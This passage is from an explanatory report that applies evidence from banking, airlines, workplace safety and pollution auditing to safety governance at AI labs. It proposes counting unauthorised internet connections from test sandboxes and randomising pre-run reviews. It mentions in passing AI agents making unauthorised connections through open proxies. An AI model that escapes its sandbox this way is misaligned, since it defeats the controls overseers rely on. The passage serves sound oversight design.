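Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a tool that managers can install, a mistake companies might make if they try to learn from the Navy by copying its training, slogans or drills. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and the way it distributes power, and it affects which objections people think they can make. *NASA Cultures* quotes a researcher who calls organisational culture a "slippery concept", though its contributors still find it useful. NASA used the language of a safety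 culture when it claimed that anyone could stop an operation, but it lacked the habits that would have made the claim true.

Official critics can fail in the same way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team appoints someone to argue against the majority. The appointment has limited effect when the critic does not believe the argument or colleagues treat the role as a formality. A critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

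They argue that an objection has more effect if the company agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, and their best example comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often use an "error budget". If managers promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company releases no new features until the service is reliable again. Product managers can appeal to senior executives, but an override is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

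An error budget works because downtime is easy to count and costs the company money. It also accepts some failure, which would make little sense for catastrophes. A lab could still use one for sandboxes. It might allow two unauthorised internet connections per quarter and, after the third, suspend all tests run with safeguards off until an outside team had checked the network. The executives would have to agree to this before they knew which release it would delay.

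## Statistical studies and field experiments in other industries

Unlike accident investigators, economists and psychologists have compared large numbers of banks, factories and airlines, most of which never had a disaster. They have also run experiments that assigned safety measures at random. None of this research covers frontier labs, but some of it measures features that labs also have, such as a risk officer's rank, a financial target or an auditor paid by the company.

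### Bank risk officers and the financial crisis

Banks employ risk officers to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses grow with the risks they take. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks that gave these officers more standing did better in the 2007–08 crisis. The study covers 72 listed US banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and uses company filings to build an index of each bank's risk management from 1994 to 2009.

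The index combines six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Two concern the board's risk committee: whether an independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. The share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Even in 2009, though, fewer than half of these officers were among the five best-paid executives.

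Ellul and Yerramilli measured "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis (roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outranks five-sixths of the others) had about 11% lower tail risk during it. They also had a smaller share of bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5% lower tail risk when comparing different banks, and 13% lower when comparing each bank with itself in other years. The average loss on a bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement.

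Pay alone explained less. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither was clearly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. During the crisis, lower tail risk was linked mainly to better board oversight. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, in which lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer mortgage defaults. Still, the banking evidence supports having both a senior officer and an attentive board more strongly than it supports a high salary.

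### Why cautious firms make risk officers look effective

A cautious bank may give its risk officer a senior post and also avoid dangerous loans, but it would have avoided those loans without the officer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 banks, half are cautious, each with a 5% chance of a large loss, and half are bold, each with a 20% chance. The risk officers don't change either probability.

| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Share with a large loss |
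|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful risk officer | 400 banks, 20 losses | 100 banks, 20 losses | 8% |
| Weak risk officer | 100 banks, 5 losses | 400 banks, 80 losses | 17% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that powerful officers halve the risk. A related problem is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A bank that plans to take large risks might hire a strong officer to control them. This would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making a useful officer appear to have no effect.

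To find out which pattern was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that had suffered the worst falls did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks, and it remained weaker over the next decade. This suggests that a bank's lasting attitude to risk affects both its losses and its risk officer's standing, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what risk officers achieve. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* (2016) found weaker risk management at banks whose chief executives it classed as materialistic, which may be one source of that attitude.

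Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of anything permanent, such as an unchanging culture. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in attitude, as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for changes in risk management that did not come from the bank's own attitude. They predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. Those banks' decisions should not directly affect this bank's losses years later, so any link between the predicted index and its losses ought to run through its own risk management. They still found a link. But the method would fail if, for example, regulators had pressed all banks of a certain size to hire better risk officers and take fewer risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude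 only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the entire result.

### A law that made banks appoint risk officers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) used the law as a natural experiment, because banks that had to make these appointments had not chosen them out of caution. According to Drexel LeBow, the sample was listed banks that had at least $3 billion in assets in any year from 2005 to 2015. The study compared changes in risk at banks that the law forced to act with changes at other banks, including some that had already complied. It also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, which should otherwise be similar.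 Neither comparison gave any evidence that the committees or the officers changed how much risk banks took.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that setting up a committee did not lower a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, presumably because it helps a bank choose its risks well. That may satisfy the bank's owners, but it offers little reassurance to people outside the bank who would suffer if it failed.

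These results conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they seem to. The law required banks to have a risk officer, while most of the 2012 index measures that officer's rank and the board's attention. A bank could therefore comply with the law but ignore its risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, an earlier version of the Dodd-Frank study, considers whether banks treated the requirements as "nothing more than a nuisance". Ellul and Yerramilli's results also tended to be stronger in crisis years, and the US had no new banking crisis in the years just after the law, so a real benefit might not have had time to appear.

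In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would form internal safety teams. If the companies behave as these banks did, the teams will change little unless they also have senior leaders and a board that pays attention to them.

### Technology executives and data breaches

Research on security is thinner, and much of it concerns executives who run a company's computer systems rather than security chiefs. Using data from 2003 to 2008, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang found in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* that companies with an information technology (IT) executive in the top management team were less likely to have a breach. An earlier version by Kwon, Rees and Wang, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status*, drew on 232 breaches at listed companies and gave a coefficient of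 −0.366 (standard error 0.215). If that comes from a logistic model, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of a breach were about 31% lower at these companies, with a 95% range from less than half the odds to slightly higher odds.

*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. It also argues that no single executive can reduce the risk alone. This fits the banking evidence, in which the board seemed to matter as well as the officer. But the companies may already have been better at security before these chief executives arrived.

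Reverse causation is a particular problem here because companies often reorganise after a breach. If a company responds by bringing its security chief into top management, a researcher may find that companies with senior security chiefs have more breaches. Karanja et al. (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, studied companies that hired a security chief between 2010 and 2014. People who filled new posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the chief information officer, who runs the company's IT. New posts may have better access to the chief executive because something has just gone wrong. The difference could also mean that the post loses this access once its first holder leaves, although Karanja et al. compared different companies and did not follow the same posts over time.

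Breach counts, like the labs' incident counts, may also rise because a better security chief finds more breaches. For all these reasons, the studies are a poor guide to whether a lab's security chief should report to the chief executive or to the head of research.

### Financial pressure, injuries and airline accidents

Researchers have better data on what happens when managers are short of money. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was stronger among smaller airlines. Struggling airlines may have spent too little on safety, but bad management could also have caused both the low profits and the accidents, or the accidents could have lowered profits by driving passengers away.

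A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found instead that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% by which profits missed or exceeded the target. An airline far below its target can't reach it by postponing maintenance, and one far above has no need to. The article also describes profits as being compared with the airline's recent past, so Madsen may have inferred the targets instead of using figures that managers had set.

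Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern in injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had collected from individual workplaces. Companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%. Employees at the companies that met or just beat their forecasts had heavier workloads, and those companies had made unusual cuts to spending that managers can postpone, such as training.

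The study's strength is that it compares companies that just met their forecasts with both those that missed and those that easily beat them. If a shortage of money caused the injuries, companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most, and if rapid growth caused them, companies that easily beat their forecasts should have. But managers did not land just above a forecast by chance. Those who push hard to meet forecasts may also run their factories harder all year, in which case their management style caused the injuries, not the forecast.

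Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) used the US government's annual injury survey, as Carrier Management (2016) reports, and found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after it lost cash, and fell after it gained cash. An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), compared each workplace with itself and looked at gains and losses of cash that plausibly came from outside the company's control. Bad management could cause both financial losses and injuries, but it can't explain why injuries fall when cash arrives for reasons outside the company's control. The main weakness is that the same outside event might also change the work, for instance by bringing in more orders.

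Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value falls substantially as injuries rise, so these savings may be expensive for shareholders. Lenders can create similar pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse when companies broke their loan terms and creditors gained more control over the business.

Outside attention can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it could face both pressure to meet forecasts and more questions about safety. Analysts will find it easier to ask about injuries, which employers have to record, than about open proxies.

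Unlike the companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied, the leading labs are not short of cash, so the studies of targets are more relevant to them. A rich company can still face a release date that it can only just meet. If labs follow the same pattern, managers will refuse more requests to stop a test when the deadline is close but achievable than when it is far off or already missed. A lab could check this from its own records.

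### Changing supervisors, inspections and auditors

Experiments keep cautious firms from skewing the comparison, because random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of them in each group. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) changed how factory supervisors talked to workers. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who hired pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

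| Experiment | Who took part | What chance decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar and Polachek | 14 paired work groups at a plant with 364 workers | Which supervisors received feedback on how they discussed safety | Better scores for safety climate and in safety audits |
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 similar ones | Which workplaces the regulator inspected | 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs |
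| Duflo and colleagues | Industrial plants, over two years | Which plants could no longer choose and pay their own auditors | More truthful audits and lower emissions |

Safety climate is workers' shared impression of how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. Zohar proposes that workers form this impression from ordinary remarks, so if a supervisor mentions only the deadline, they conclude that the deadline matters more than safety, whatever the safety manual requires. In the 2014 trial, researchers asked seven to nine workers per supervisor about their most recent conversations with that supervisor, then showed the supervisor in two private sessions how often safety and production had come up. In an earlier trial, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback and also shared the results with their managers.

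The improvement is interesting for labs because the measure is cheap and leaves everyone's formal authority unchanged. But the trial covered one plant, where supervisors in the two groups could talk to each other, and a better safety climate does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. If three workers in a hundred had an injury each year, the whole plant would have about 11 injured workers a year, too few to detect a modest improvement. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* reports higher scores for both climate and behaviour in a field experiment with 520 health care employees at five organisations, so the effect on scores does not seem limited to one factory.

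Levine and colleagues studied enough workplaces to count injuries directly. Employers might record fewer injuries after an inspection without having fewer, but compensation costs also fell. That makes underreporting less likely to be the whole explanation, since an injured worker who claims money is harder to leave out. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the research had found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. So outside inspectors can make workplaces safer without visibly damaging the business, at least where they know what a dangerous workplace looks like.

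The Gujarat experiment is the most directly relevant to AI companies, because they choose and pay their outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants once did with their auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and rewarded accuracy. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution in response.

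Duflo and colleagues changed all these things together, so the experiment can't show how much the central fund would achieve by itself. The rechecks may have been essential, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and find out whether the auditor lied. A second evaluator could recheck a sandbox in the same way, but not a model's intentions. A fund for AI auditors could therefore remove their reason to please the client and still leave them unable to prove who was right.

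### Why catastrophes are harder to study than injuries

Injuries are common enough for a study of this size to detect a 9% reduction. If each of the 409 workplaces without an inspection had ten injuries, they would have 4,090 in total, and a 9% reduction would leave the inspected workplaces with about 3,720. If the injuries were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 90, far smaller than this gap of 370.

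If an accident had a 1% chance per company per year, 409 companies would have about four in a year, and a 9% reduction would prevent less than half of one. A study would need about 183,000 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Even if a measure halved the risk, the study would need about 4,700 company-years in each group, which would take six frontier labs, with three in each group, more than 1,500 years.

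The banking research only partly avoids this difficulty. Ellul and Yerramilli measure tail risk using a bank's bad days, but a bank has about a dozen of these every year, and most are nowhere near a collapse. A risk officer might slightly reduce the losses on those days without preventing a decision that bankrupts the bank. They also chose their sample from the largest banks at the end of 2007, which leaves out any that had failed earlier.

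Researchers can count smaller failures instead, but only if those failures lead to the larger one. BP's injury rate was almost no guide to the danger of an explosion at Texas City. Unauthorised connections from a sandbox are a better choice, because an agent has to make one before it can attack anybody outside. Counting them would not help predict whether someone will steal a model's weights.

A lab could learn more by experimenting on its test runs than by waiting for comparisons between companies. It could randomly choose which runs an engineer with stop authority reviews beforehand, then count the runs in each group that had unauthorised connections. If 3% of unreviewed runs had one and reviews halved that rate, about 1,500 runs in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The lab would have to keep the groups on separate servers, because otherwise an engineer who closed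 an open proxy during a review would also close it for unreviewed runs.
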